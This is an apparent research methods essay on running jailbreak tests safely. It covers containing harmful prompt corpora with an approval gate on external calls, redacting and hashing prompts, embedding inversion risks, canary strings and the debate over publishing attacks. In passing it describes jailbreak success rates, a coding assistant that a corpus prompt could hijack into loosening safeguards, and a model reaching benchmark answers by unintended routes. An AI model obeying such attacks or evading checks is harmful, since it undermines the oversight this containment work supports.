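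The ADVERSA test shows that each of the three products complied with a harmful request at least once, but it doesn't establish a precise rate. Even if the 15 conversations were a random sample of independent attempts, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 52%. The test also can't explain the refusals because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a tester outside a closed system can't tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface blocked a request. A provider may also change or withdraw the model before anybody repeats the work.

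Published weights let other researchers repeat an experiment on the same model years later. But the weakness found in the open-weight models may not appear in a commercial product, which may add filters, hidden instructions and a far more capable model. Chowdhury and colleagues did their most detailed analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Their results are a good reason to look for the same pattern in commercial products, but do not show that any product has it.

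A team studying causes or comparing methods should work on its own machines, but a claim about a named product requires a test of that product. Keeping all testing local would be a mistake, because the systems that millions of people use would then be tested only by their makers and by anyone willing to ignore the terms of service.

When a team does need the commercial service, it can usually send fewer prompts than it planned. It can first use harmless prompts to find faults in its software, then try the attacks on an open-weight model, and only then send a sample to the provider. For an attack success rate of around 15%, 200 prompts give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and 50 prompts give about 10. If the team only needs to know whether the product has a serious weakness, 50 prompts may be enough.

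### Rented servers, routing services and bans on publication

Many university groups have no machine large enough for a big open-weight model, so they rent one. The prompts are then on another company's hardware, but no model provider receives them and no outside classifier has to process them. Whether this counts as an external call depends on who controls the server. If the team administers the server, encrypts its disk and can erase it, one approval for the whole project seems enough, once somebody has read the hosting company's acceptable-use rules. If the hosting company runs the model and the team sends it prompts, every prompt is an external call, even though the weights are public. The model developer's licence applies in either case. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta could revoke the right to use Llama 2, an open-weight model.

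A routing service gives customers access to many providers through one account. This is convenient for comparing models, but each prompt reaches at least two companies. The provider's permission to send harmful prompts does not apply to the router, and a zero-retention agreement with the provider does not cover the router's logs. The provider's terms still apply when the team uses a router. Anthropic, for example, applies its 30-day rule for covered models on every platform that offers them. The router may also send the same request to different hosts on different days, which makes it unclear what the test measured. A direct connection is better unless the research question concerns the router.

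A provider may also permit the test but bar publication. The transmission is then authorised, but if the team's purpose was to inform the public, it is not needed, because an unpublished result does not serve that purpose. Most restrictions are milder than a ban. As CyberScoop describes Anthropic's policy on reporting security flaws, researchers must not disclose a flaw to the public or a third party without notice from the company, but the company says that it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Such a delay is reasonable, but a veto is not, because a company that can block unfavourable results will make its models look safer than they are, even if every published number is correct. Before sending the first prompt, the team should agree in writing with the provider on what it may publish and when. If the provider insists on a veto, it is better to test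 something else.

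## How a gate on external calls works

The gate lets through only the external calls that match a written approval. It is needed because a provider's permission to test with 150 prompts doesn't prevent someone from sending the rest of the corpus by accident.

Parts of such a gate already exist in working systems. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Hawk, a platform for running AI evaluations. *Using Models*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect. Such documentation or recent research provides precedents for a network closed by default, a trial run without any provider and joint decisions by two people. The written run request, the checks on each prompt, the planted test string and the comparison with the provider's records are proposals adapted from ordinary security practice. Nobody has measured how well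 the whole sequence works.

### Where corpus text can leave

Most teams remember the target model. Text can also leave through at least eight other channels:

| Channel | What leaves | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Attack prompts | They seldom do, but they forget repeats and retries |
| Hosted judge or labelling model | Seed prompts and model outputs | It feels like scoring, not sending |
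| Embedding service, which turns text into numbers so that software can find similar items | Every text it compares | Teams use it to remove duplicates before any test begins |
| Experiment tracker | Prompts and outputs saved as examples | Uploading starts with the run |
| Error reports | Whatever the program was handling when it crashed | It happens only on failure |
| Cloud coding assistant | Any file it opens | The engineer is working on something else |
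| Tools that the provider runs, such as web search | Search terms and web addresses | The provider makes the call |
| Dataset hub | Whole files | A "private" file is still on the hub's computers |
| Log storage and backups | Full transcripts | They run on a schedule |

Labelling can expose prompts to outside services, which is easy to overlook because the models never answer the prompts. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models sort 3,133 prompts into requests for working code and requests for information. This produced no malware, as they point out, but the 15,665 labelling decisions involved sending the prompts to two outside services, OpenRouter and Ollama Cloud. The added exposure was small because the prompts all came from published benchmarks. A team that used the same method on unpublished prompts would send each one out five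 times before testing anything.

Software often comes with built-in trackers and error reporting. Hawk sends telemetry (automatic reports on how the software is running) to two outside companies, Datadog and Sentry. Telemetry need not contain prompts, but a crash report may include the text that caused the crash. Inspect also accepts add-ons for logging and monitoring. According to UK AISI's *Extensions*, Inspect finds these automatically once a package containing them is installed, so installing a package could open a new external channel without any change to the experiment's code.

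A local firewall can't control the tools that a provider runs on its own computers. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises people to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access. If a target model searches the web for part of an attack prompt, the search company receives that text too.

### Coding assistants

A coding assistant is a model that reads and edits a software project for an engineer. Cloud-based assistants send the contents of the files they open to a provider. Suppose an engineer asks one why the scoring script crashes on row 212. The assistant opens the data file, which sends part of the corpus to the provider even though nobody has started a test.

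The assistant has also read an attack prompt, which may work on it as it would on a target model. Most prompts asking for help with fraud would probably only make it refuse to continue. But some corpora contain attacks on models that can take actions, and a coding assistant can often edit files and run commands. If such an attack worked, the assistant could do much more damage than a judge that only returns a label, because it could change labels or loosen the gate's settings.

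Running the assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the engineer's machine, doesn't solve this. University of Cambridge guidance describes a sandbox that hides the rest of the machine but still gives the assistant the files for its current project. A cloud assistant also needs a connection to its provider, so the network rules have to allow that connection.

The corpus should therefore be outside the project, in storage that the assistant's account cannot read. The project needs only placeholder records. Many assistants accept a list of files to ignore, which helps prevent accidents, but the list is a setting in the assistant and doesn't change who can open those files.

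### Closing the network from outside the program

The program that runs the test should start with no network access, and something outside the program should enforce this, such as a firewall or the hosting platform. A block inside the program stops working when somebody edits the code or adds a library that ignores it.

Hawk follows this principle for the sandboxes in which AI agents run commands. By default, a sandbox can reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers in the same test. In one version, the network controls sit outside the virtual machine, so code inside it cannot loosen them. At its strict level, Hawk will not start a run if one of its controls is missing, which is much safer than printing a warning and continuing.

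A corpus team can't simply copy this design, because it guards against a misbehaving agent, whereas a corpus usually leaks through the runner, the program that calls the models. Hawk's sandbox confines the agent's commands, and UK AISI explains that Inspect's sandboxes likewise isolate the work of tools, such as running shell commands. But Hawk's prompts leave through the runner, which METR treats as trusted and leaves with an open network. The team therefore has to close the runner's network as well.

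METR's handling of provider keys, the passwords that let software call a hosted model, is more directly useful. The runner holds no provider keys. It sends its requests to an intermediary program called Middleman and identifies itself with a short-lived token. If a corpus team lets its runner connect only to such an intermediary, a script that tries to call a provider directly can't reach it and has no key. The gate's checks then belong in the intermediary.

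Permitting only one destination also avoids a weakness in METR's rules. METR acknowledges that they cannot stop data from going to an allowed host, for example by being uploaded to a site that distributes software packages. Installing the packages before loading the corpus removes the need to allow that site.

### A trial with placeholders and a stub model

The whole experiment should run once without harmful text before anyone requests permission to send any. For this run, the corpus is a file of placeholders such as [HARMFUL REQUEST: FRAUD], and a stub model replaces each target. The stub is a few lines of code that return prepared replies.

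Offline trials have good precedents. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied the reliability of automated judges in *Style Over Substance* and released an offline test that runs their full pipeline without API access. Their demonstration data is harmless placeholder text. The *Custom Model Evaluation* guide for EvalScope, another evaluation framework, uses a stand-in called MockLLM to show how to connect a new model. Zhou and colleagues present their test as an aid to reproducing the study. It shows that a judging pipeline can run offline, but does not show that offline trials prevent leaks.

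To be useful for containment, the trial needs a closed network and a record of every connection the firewall blocks. That record will often reveal channels the team forgot to list, such as a tracker trying to upload its first results. The stub should return a refusal, a harmless "compliant" reply, an empty reply and an error, because some channels open only when something goes wrong. The team should also check that the number of attempted calls to each model matches its forecast.

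### The run request and the second person

Suppose the team wants to send 150 attack prompts to three hosted models, twice each:

150 × 3 × 2 = 900 calls

The engineer writes a run request:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Endpoints | Three named models, each at its developer's own API |
| Purpose | Compare attack success rates on fraud prompts |
| Approved items | 150 identifiers, each with a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes) |
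| Permission | Dated copies of the providers' terms or written consent |
| Budget | 945 attempts, which leaves 5% for retries |
| Expiry | Seven days |

The budget should count attempted calls, because a spending limit is a poor measure of exposure. Zhou and colleagues had seven language-model judges assess 600 model replies and 2,700 altered versions of them. That comes to 23,100 calls before any repeats, yet the whole study cost less than $10 in API fees, so a $50 cap would barely have constrained it.

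A second person then approves or rejects the request. UK AISI says its sandboxing tools are meant to support a similar process, in which a senior responsible owner and a technical lead decide case by case how to isolate an AI agent. The same division of work suits a run request because the technical lead knows what the code will send, and the owner can ask whether the team needs to send it.

One approval should cover the whole run. A person who has to approve 900 calls one at a time will soon stop reading them.

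A list of approved items does not work when another model writes the attacks during the test, as in Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA experiment. The request can then name only the seed prompts, the model that writes the attacks and the maximum number of rounds. This is a weaker safeguard because the approver has not seen the text that will be sent, so such runs should have smaller budgets.

### What happens on each call

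The runner asks the gate to send an item by its identifier. The gate fetches the text itself, after making these checks:

```
send(run, item, endpoint):
    refuse unless a second person approved run
    refuse if run has expired
    refuse unless endpoint is in run.endpoints
    refuse unless item is in run.items and its hash matches,
        or item is a response from this run
           and endpoint is an approved judge
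    refuse if run.attempts_left is 0

    subtract 1 from run.attempts_left
    log time, run.id, item.id, endpoint
    reply = transmit(item.text, endpoint,
                     tools off, fallbacks off, retries off)
    log reply.status, provider's request number
    store reply with the corpus and return its identifier
```

The gate subtracts each attempt from the budget before sending the prompt, because a provider may receive and store a prompt even if the reply never comes back. The gate must also check and reduce the budget in a single step. Inspect makes up to 10 calls at once by default, and several of them could otherwise use the same last attempt.

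The separate rule for judges is necessary because nobody can approve a model's response before it exists. The gate can at least make sure that the response came from the approved run.

The log contains identifiers but no text, so an engineer can investigate a fault without reading the corpus, and a leaked log exposes very little. Random identifiers are better than hashes, because anyone who has a prompt can calculate its hash and check the log to see whether the team used it. The evaluation framework may also keep fuller records. UK AISI's *Model APIs* explains that Inspect can save the raw request and response in a transcript. Such a transcript needs the same protection as the corpus.

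### Testing the block and checking the bill

To test the gate, the team can plant a harmless but unique string, such as "copper-lantern-4471", in a corpus record that no run request covers. An engineer then tries to send the record through the gate, which should refuse it. Next, the engineer tries to bypass the gate by sending the string straight from the runner to an outside server that the team controls. The engineer then checks that server's log, because an error message on the runner doesn't prove that nothing arrived. To test the error reports too, the engineer can deliberately cause a crash while the program is handling the string.

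The engineer should also send an approved harmless record and confirm that it arrives, because a broken network connection would pass every test of the block. The tests cover only the channels the team tried, with that day's settings, so the team needs to repeat them before each run.

After the run, the team compares the gate's log with each provider's usage record. If the log shows 304 attempts to one provider and the provider counted 310, six calls are missing from the log. A client library may have retried some calls automatically, or somebody may have used the key elsewhere. A lower count at the provider is less worrying, because providers may not count rejected requests.

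This comparison is much easier if the run has its own key, since some usage records give only daily totals. It still cannot detect prompts somebody pasted into a personal account.

### Hosted judges and local judges

The run request above covers only calls to the targets. If a hosted judge labels every response, it adds 900 calls and brings the total to 1,800. These calls contain the model outputs, which are the riskiest text, and usually the seed prompt as well. A panel of three hosted judges, as in ADVERSA, would add 2,700 calls.

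A local judge removes all of these calls, but it requires hardware and may be less accurate. The team has to measure the judge's accuracy on its own responses, for example by having staff label a sample, which means they have to read harmful text.

Local judges can be at least as accurate as hosted ones. Zhou and colleagues changed the framing of harmful replies without changing their content, and counted how often this changed a correct verdict from each judge. In the worst case for each judge, the figure was 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini, which is available only as a hosted service, 12.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The study reached the last two through APIs, but their weights are published, so a team with suitable hardware could run either of them itself. The hosted judges in the study were mostly small, cheap models, and larger ones might have done better.

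If only a hosted judge is accurate enough, the team can use a local judge for all 900 responses and send a sample of 90 to the hosted one. The team can also send each response back to the company whose model wrote it. No new company then receives the text, but each model grades its own work.

If nobody names a grader, Inspect uses the model under test. This can make an offline trial misleading, because the stub target also acts as the grader and the trial shows no external grading calls. When the engineer replaces the stub with a hosted model, that model also becomes the grader, and the number of external calls doubles. Naming the grader, even in the trial, prevents this.

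### Settings that look like blocks

Many settings give less protection than their names suggest. Inspect, for example, has a setting for turning off prompt caching, the temporary storage of prompt text for reuse. UK AISI notes that for OpenAI models it turns off only the caching that the user marked explicitly, and OpenAI's automatic caching continues. Another setting controls whether OpenAI stores responses. UK AISI's *Model Providers* gives storage as the default in one passage but states in another that Inspect does not store messages by default. An engineer who cares whether responses are stored should set the value explicitly, but the setting does not control the provider's abuse-monitoring logs.

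Similarly, the word "Ollama" in a configuration file doesn't show that the text stays on the machine. Inspect lists Ollama among its local options, but Young and Moody used Ollama's cloud service to reach three of their five models. An Inspect user may also have a default model saved in an environment variable, a setting that programs read automatically. The documentation recommends the option "--model none" for evaluations that should not use that model.

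These settings are still worth using, but only as a supplement to the closed network. If a setting means something other than expected, the firewall should still block the call.

### Retries and fallbacks

Evaluation software repeats failed calls so that a brief fault does not ruin a long run. Young and Moody allowed three attempts per call, which is normal. One of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, returned no usable label for 430 prompts. If all three attempts were used for each of these prompts, the provider received 860 more transmissions than there were decisions. The true figure could be lower, because some of the failures may have been unreadable replies rather than failed calls.

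Retries can also multiply. Inspect can repeat a call, and UK AISI mentions that a provider's client library may also retry within each of Inspect's attempts. If both allow three attempts, the 900 calls in the example could become 8,100. The gate therefore switches off the library's retries and counts each repeat against the budget of 945 calls. When the budget runs out, the run stops, and the engineer has to explain what happened before getting more calls.

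Inspect has an optional setting that passes a request refused by one Claude model to another. These fallbacks are harder to count because Anthropic's servers handle them within the same request, so only one call passes through the gate. In a jailbreak test, the refusal is the result, and a reply from the second model could make the attack appear to have succeeded. The setting should stay off unless the test is about fallbacks.

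### When approval becomes routine

The second person's attention may fade with practice. The best evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people reviewing code written by AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

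The agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but they think habit fits the data better because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Reviewing code also differs from reviewing run requests, which are shorter and much rarer. A team that files one request a month probably has less to fear from habit than from an approver who doesn't want to delay a colleague.

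Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long streaks of approvals, but they tested neither. A team of three can't rotate much. Software can check the expiry date, hashes and arithmetic, leaving the approver the questions that need judgement, such as whether 50 prompts would do instead of 150. Somebody should also occasionally submit a request with a deliberate fault, such as a permission that covers a different model. If the approver signs it, the gate should still block the run, because the fake request lists only placeholders and has a budget of zero.

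## How to record and report tests without reproducing raw prompts

The gate controls what a team sends out during a test, but not what it publishes afterwards. Even if all 900 calls go through an approved run, somebody can still paste the best attack prompt into an appendix. Some researchers think such prompts should be published. A team that withholds them needs other ways to describe them, so that readers can still check as much of the work as possible.

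### Text that works when pasted

The safest way to define a raw prompt is by what the text does when someone pastes it into a model. A raw prompt either makes a harmful request or gets one past the safeguards, perhaps after a trivial repair such as filling in a gap.

Under this definition, the file format doesn't matter. A screenshot counts because a phone can copy the text from it. So do a compressed file, a translation the model understands, and a script that assembles the text when it runs. The sentence "prompt 41 concerns a charity fraud" does not count, because it contains no request to the model. Masking offensive words with asterisks rarely helps, since a model can usually read the result as easily as a person can. An attack on an open-weight model still counts after the developer has fixed the weakness, because people can keep running the old weights.

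A team can test a redaction by giving it to a colleague who has not seen the original. The redaction fails if the colleague can turn it into a working prompt within ten minutes on a local model. Passing this test is only weak evidence of safety, because an attacker may have more skill and time.

### Eight substitutes, from least to most revealing

| Substitute | What a reader can check | What an attacker can recover |
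|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counts | The arithmetic and the size of the sample | Which model is weakest |
| Hazard category | Whether the test covered the harms in the conclusion | Which topics a model handles badly |
| Hash | Whether a text the reader already has is the one tested | The identity of any prompt the attacker can guess |
| Attack family | Whether the test resembles other tests | Where to look for public examples |
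| Sanitised paraphrase | Whether the prompts fit their category | The idea of the request, and sometimes a usable seed prompt |
| Truncated excerpt | Whether the prompts look realistic | The whole text, if it is public |
| Embedding vector | Duplicates and the spread of topics | Much of a short text, sometimes all of it |
| Template with gaps | Nearly everything about the attack | The reusable attack |

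The order is a judgement and can change when the corpus is public. Ten words from a public prompt are usually enough to find the rest with a search engine, so an excerpt then reveals as much as the full text.

Counts alone can reveal which prompt worked. If a table reports that an attack succeeded on 1 of 1 fraud prompts, and the public corpus contains only one fraud prompt, readers can identify it. Merging such small groups loses little information, because a success rate for one prompt means almost nothing.

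A polite rewording of a seed prompt often works as a seed prompt itself. The writer should therefore describe what the prompt asks for ("asks for help deceiving donors") rather than reword it as an instruction.

Counts cannot show whether the judge's labels were right, and they can hide differences between models. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. When each model gave only its most likely answer, all four had an attack success rate of 0%. The researchers then estimated how much probability each model assigned to harmful alternatives by following up to two choices at each of the first eight tokens. The estimates ranged from 0.002 for one model to 0.211 for another. They are rough because eight tokens cover only the start of an answer, but the researchers could report them without printing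 any prompts.

Under attack, three of the four models reached 100%, meaning that each of the 30 requests was broken by at least one of 1,800 attempts. Readers who cannot see the prompts depend on such details, so a team that withholds prompts should report the number of requests, the number of attempts at each and the rule for counting a request as broken.

### What a hash hides

The run request lists a hash, a short code, beside each approved prompt. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so a list of hashes looks like a safe way to record which prompts a team used.

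But anyone can hash a text they already have. The 100 JailbreakBench requests are public, so an attacker can hash all of them and identify any that match the team's list. If the list also gives the judge's labels, the attacker learns which requests each model answered. Combining the 100 requests with 1,000 public templates gives 100,000 candidates, which an ordinary laptop can hash in about a second. A plain hash therefore hides only text that nobody can guess or find on the internet, however long the text is.

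If a test item is public, any reader can use its hash to confirm exactly what the team tested. The team should say how it cleaned the text before hashing it, because one extra space changes the whole hash.

A keyed hash mixes a secret into the calculation. The standard method, HMAC, works like this:

tag = HMAC(key, text)

A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an attacker who has all 100 requests but not the key cannot calculate any of the tags. Ordinary readers can't check the tags either, but the team can give the key to an auditor, who can then match the tags to the texts. A salt is weaker because it is a random value that the team publishes beside the hash, so an attacker can add it to each guess.

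If the key to a keyed hash leaks, anyone who has it can test guesses against the tags, as they could with a plain hash. Using one key for the whole corpus also reveals repeated prompts, because identical texts produce identical tags, and lets an auditor with that key test guesses about every item. A separate key for each item avoids both problems. The team can publish the tags before the test and later hand over one prompt with its key. The recipient can then confirm that nobody swapped the prompt, without learning anything about the others.

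### Recovering text from embeddings

Teams often use an embedding service to find duplicates, then keep or share the vectors (the lists of numbers that represent each text). Because people can't interpret these numbers by reading them, they tend to treat the vectors as anonymous.

*TextCrafter* (2025), which proposes a defence, states the risk formally. An attacker succeeds when

Sim(x, A(f)) ≥ τ

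where x is the original text, f is its vector, A is the attacker's decoder, Sim measures how alike two texts are, and τ is the threshold for calling them a match. The defender can add noise to f to push the similarity below τ. But the noisy vector also has to stay close to the original, or it will no longer find duplicates. Noise is also the mitigation in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which re-examined a well-known claim that embeddings reveal almost as much as the text itself.

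Text can still be recovered from recent commercial embeddings. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters from the embeddings of three models, using 800 texts in each of five categories. The attack worked best on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, where it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

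Those lengths are close to the length of a seed prompt. The harmful prompts in Zhang and colleagues' tests of content guards averaged about 86 characters. Attack prompts are often much longer, and Elaasar and Lopes's study provides no figures for them. The study also used only one attack configuration, and Elaasar and Lopes warn against using it to rank the models. But an exact match is a strict standard, because an attacker who recovers a seed prompt with two words wrong has still recovered the request.

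*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that every reconstruction attack in its overview needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. This requirement offers little protection with a commercial model, since any customer can query it. A team should protect vectors as strictly as the text, and publish the number of duplicates instead of the vectors.

### Where raw text goes during a project

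Raw prompts leak more often through ordinary work than through a mistaken decision to publish them. Copies end up in places that nobody thinks of as part of the corpus.

| Place | How the text gets there | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Main store | The team puts it there | Encrypted disk; named accounts only |
| Cache | Software keeps answers to avoid repeating calls | Put it inside the main store; empty it after each run |
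| Notebook | It saves results under the code that produced them | Print identifiers; clear the results before saving |
| Log | The program records the request that failed | Log identifiers and error codes |
| Screenshot | Someone asks a colleague about an odd response | Share the identifier instead; delete old images weekly |
| Draft | An author pastes in an example "for now" | Use placeholders from the first draft |
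| Supplement | Someone zips the whole project folder | Build the release from an empty folder and scan it |

Encryption protects a stolen laptop, but not against a colleague who has already logged in, which is why the store also needs restricted accounts.

Each copy should have a deletion date. A team might empty the cache after every run, delete unneeded responses once somebody has checked their labels, and delete the rest a fixed time after publication. Backups need the same dates, or restoring one will bring the text back. Deleting the team's copies does not delete the provider's. Once a response is deleted, the team can no longer answer questions about its label, so the period after publication should be long enough for other researchers to raise them.

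Logs of refusals can also contain harmful text, because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can include details that the answer leaves out. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning and answers from 15 such models on about 41,000 prompts each, and had two of the 15 score both parts for harm. The reasoning scored as more harmful on average for all 15 models, though by at most 0.028 on a five-point scale, because most of the material was mild. But the sample also contained cases in which a model worked through harmful details and then refused. A team that moves only the answers judged harmful into its restricted store will leave that reasoning in the ordinary log.

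Before release, a scan can catch copies that people have missed:

1. Put everything for release into one folder, including code and version history, and unpack every archive.
2. Turn it all into plain text, including any words in images.
3. Strip capitals and punctuation from both the release and the corpus.
4. Flag any run of eight words that appears in both, showing the file name and item identifier but not the text.

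A person then checks each match. The scan needs the whole corpus, so it should run on the closed machine. Planting a corpus item in the folder shows whether the scan works. Version history matters because a line deleted from a shared project normally remains in earlier versions. Similarly, a black box drawn over a sentence in a PDF may leave the words underneath, where a reader can copy them.

This kind of scan misses paraphrases and translations. Searches for test questions in training data have the same limit. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) found that exact matching misses slightly altered text and approximate matching catches only some alterations.

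### Encrypted test sets

Jacovi and colleagues wanted to keep test questions out of training data, because a model that has already seen a question can answer from memory. They propose a remedy that takes little effort. Test creators upload the test in a password-protected archive, with the password beside it, under a licence that forbids others to distribute altered copies, including unencrypted ones. Crawlers that collect web pages for training then pick up only scrambled text. Ordinary compression is not enough, because some crawlers unpack files automatically. The researchers also ask dataset hubs not to show test data in their online viewers, and people writing papers not to print prompts that contain data.

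Publishing a password-protected archive alongside its password stops crawlers, but it relies on the good faith of people, who can read the password. A team with an adversarial safety corpus therefore has to keep the password private. Even then, anyone can download the archive and wait for the password to leak, and the team cannot recall the copies. It is better to keep the archive off public sites and give it only to people approved for controlled access.

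Encryption with a public password probably still works against crawlers, although there seems to be no good measurement of this. It is weaker against models that can browse the web and run code during a test, because a model with the right tools could presumably download an archive and enter the password printed next to it. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model, and argue that keeping the test set private closes only one of them. A model may still have learned from the documents behind the questions, or may find the answers online during the test.

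Anthropic lowered two of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, after an improved check found more cases in which the model had reached answers by unintended routes. Each score fell by 0.24 percentage points. In the larger group of 11 cases, the model still got eight right when Anthropic reran the questions without the leaks.

Although a jailbreak test usually has no answer key to find, a target model with web access might find the published corpus, recognise the prompt as a test and refuse for that reason. Blocking network access during the test prevents this.

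Reports seldom mention any of these controls. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and found that only 5% fully reported what the evaluators had done to keep the test questions out of training, while 21% mentioned it at all. Their proposed form allows "unknown" as an answer, which is often the right answer for a jailbreak tester because nobody outside the developer can inspect a commercial model's training data.

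### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique code that test makers put in a test's files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. The practice began with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests from 2022, and spread to other benchmarks.

Canary strings have a poor record of keeping benchmarks out of training data. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the BIG-bench string turned up in GPT-4 and two older Claude models, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce it. Google filters by the text of benchmark questions instead of by canary string. The post's author considers this method weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it catches a question whether or not the page carries the string.

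The commenter seems to be right about public benchmarks, since people often copy questions without the canary, though using both methods would catch more, as the commenter also accepted. If a corpus's owners have never published it, developers have no text to search for. If it leaks, a filter could identify it only by the canary, so the canary is worth adding even though some developers will ignore it.

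A model that reproduces the canary string was trained on some page that contained it. That page may have been a blog post about canaries, so the string does not prove that the model trained on the test. A model that did train on the test may still fail to reproduce the string, because models memorise only part of their training data.

The canary belongs in the file's header or metadata, because inside a prompt it would change what the team is testing, and the target model might recognise that it is being tested. Giving each corpus its own string also lets the team find leaks by searching public sites for it.

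### Harmless stand-ins

Sometimes a team can test a model without any harmful text by using a harmless stand-in, which is an innocuous output the model must avoid. The team then checks whether an attack can make the model produce it.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) defined an unsafe response as one containing the word "purple". They generated 3,552 questions that invite the word, trained three small open-weight models to avoid it, and tested them on 285 held-out questions.

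| Test | Responses without "purple" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, before training | 11–15% |
| Ordinary questions, after the better of two training methods | 100% |
| Attack prompts, after training | 3.5% at most |
| New attacks of a kind the models had trained on | 100% |
| Attacks designed with knowledge of that extra training | 0–9% |

If a model fails a test about fraud, the developer's definition of harmful output may have missed the case, or the system may have failed to enforce a correct definition. If the forbidden output is instead the word "purple", the definition is perfect, so every failure is a failure of enforcement. A text search can detect these failures, and nobody has to read anything unpleasant.

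The failures probably carry over to real hazards better than the successes would. If a training method cannot enforce a ban on one word against an informed attacker, it seems unlikely to enforce a ban on help with fraud, which has no clear boundary. But commercial developers put far more work into refusals than these researchers put into banning "purple", and the study used small models from several years ago. It is therefore good evidence about the training methods it tried, but weaker evidence about current products.

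Passing the test would have shown little about a defence's ability to prevent real harm. A filter that deletes every response containing "purple" solves the problem completely, but no list of words identifies every harmful answer. The test also cannot measure severity, because it treats every use of "purple" as equally bad, whereas a vague answer about fraud is much less harmful than a correct plan. A closer stand-in might forbid a harmless procedure, such as folding a paper crane. The judge would then have to decide how much of the procedure a response gave away, which involves some of the same difficulty as judging real harm.

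Teams can publish the questions and responses from such a test in full. They should still check the attack prompts, because an attack that overcomes a ban on "purple" may also overcome a ban on something dangerous. If replacing the harmless goal with a harmful one produces a working jailbreak, the prompt is a template and the team should withhold it.

### How three papers from 2026 report their attacks

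| Paper | What readers get | What the researchers hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Attack families, hazard categories, aggregate results, code | Full attack prompts, template text, records of attacks |
| Li and colleagues | Requests and excerpts from model outputs, code, data | "Directly operational" passages |
| Wu and colleagues | Aggregate results, code with instructions | Attack records, generated prompts, trained models |

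Kapoor and colleagues name the attack families but omit the wording. Their models have published weights and their harmful requests come from a public corpus, so a reader with suitable hardware can repeat the tests that used no attack. To repeat the attacks, the reader has to write new templates from the family names, and if the results differ, nobody can tell whether the new templates or the original finding was at fault. Omitting the wording therefore makes the attack results harder to verify but does not affect the rest of the paper.

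The excerpts from Li and colleagues are more convincing because readers can see what a refusal after harmful reasoning looks like. The requests are plain questions that anyone could write. Redacting the outputs phrase by phrase is riskier because the authors must recognise every operational phrase. In one example, they replaced a passage of reasoning with a summary that still lists the subjects the model had considered. Stating only that the model discussed methods before refusing would have made the same point. Redacting text in a paper protects it only if the linked data also leaves it out, so the two need checking together.

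Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tested 46 models with prompts from a generator they had trained for the purpose. They published averages and code but withheld the generated prompts and the trained generator. This looks like the most cautious approach of the three. But the public code comes with instructions for preparing the data and running the main experiments, and the training examples came from open collections, so someone with enough computing power might be able to rebuild part of what the researchers withheld. The conference checklist they completed includes one item on providing enough code and data to reproduce the results and another on safeguards against misuse, and these aims can conflict.

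One researcher found that a data-generation tool he had meant to open-source could be turned into a jailbreak, so release checks must cover code as well as text. A scan for eight-word matches will miss this because the harmful text does not exist until the program runs. Someone other than the author should run the code on the closed machine with a harmless stand-in for the hazard and check the output. If using a real hazard instead would produce a raw prompt, the team should leave that component out of the release and describe what it does in general terms.

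## The case for and against publishing attack material

The burden of withholding raw prompts falls mainly on other researchers, and some of them think it is too great. When Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench in 2024, they committed to publishing attack prompts together with the models' responses and the judge's labels. They complained that nobody could reproduce much of the earlier work, partly because the researchers behind it had withheld their prompts.

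The argument for withholding has four premises:

1. The exact text of an attack prompt lowers an attacker's costs.
2. It lowers them by more than a web search would.
3. Defenders can do without the published text.
4. Nobody can undo publication.

If all four are true, publishing the text helps attackers, does little for defenders and can't be undone. That is a reason to withhold the text, but not to hide that an attack exists or that a particular model is vulnerable to it.

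### What the text saves an attacker

The first premise is true of prompts that work. The strongest attack that Chao and colleagues tested succeeded on 78% of harmful requests to GPT-4, using about 1,000 queries per request on average. Someone who copies a successful prompt may need only one query and also avoids the work of developing the attack, which the query count excludes.

Many published attacks work less well than their authors claim. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to repeat one with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The model did respond, but most of its answers were empty or incoherent, and so of no use to an attacker. In two further experiments, they found that attacks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

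The second premise is about marginal uplift, the saving compared with the attacker's next-best option:

marginal uplift = cost of the cheapest alternative − cost with the published text

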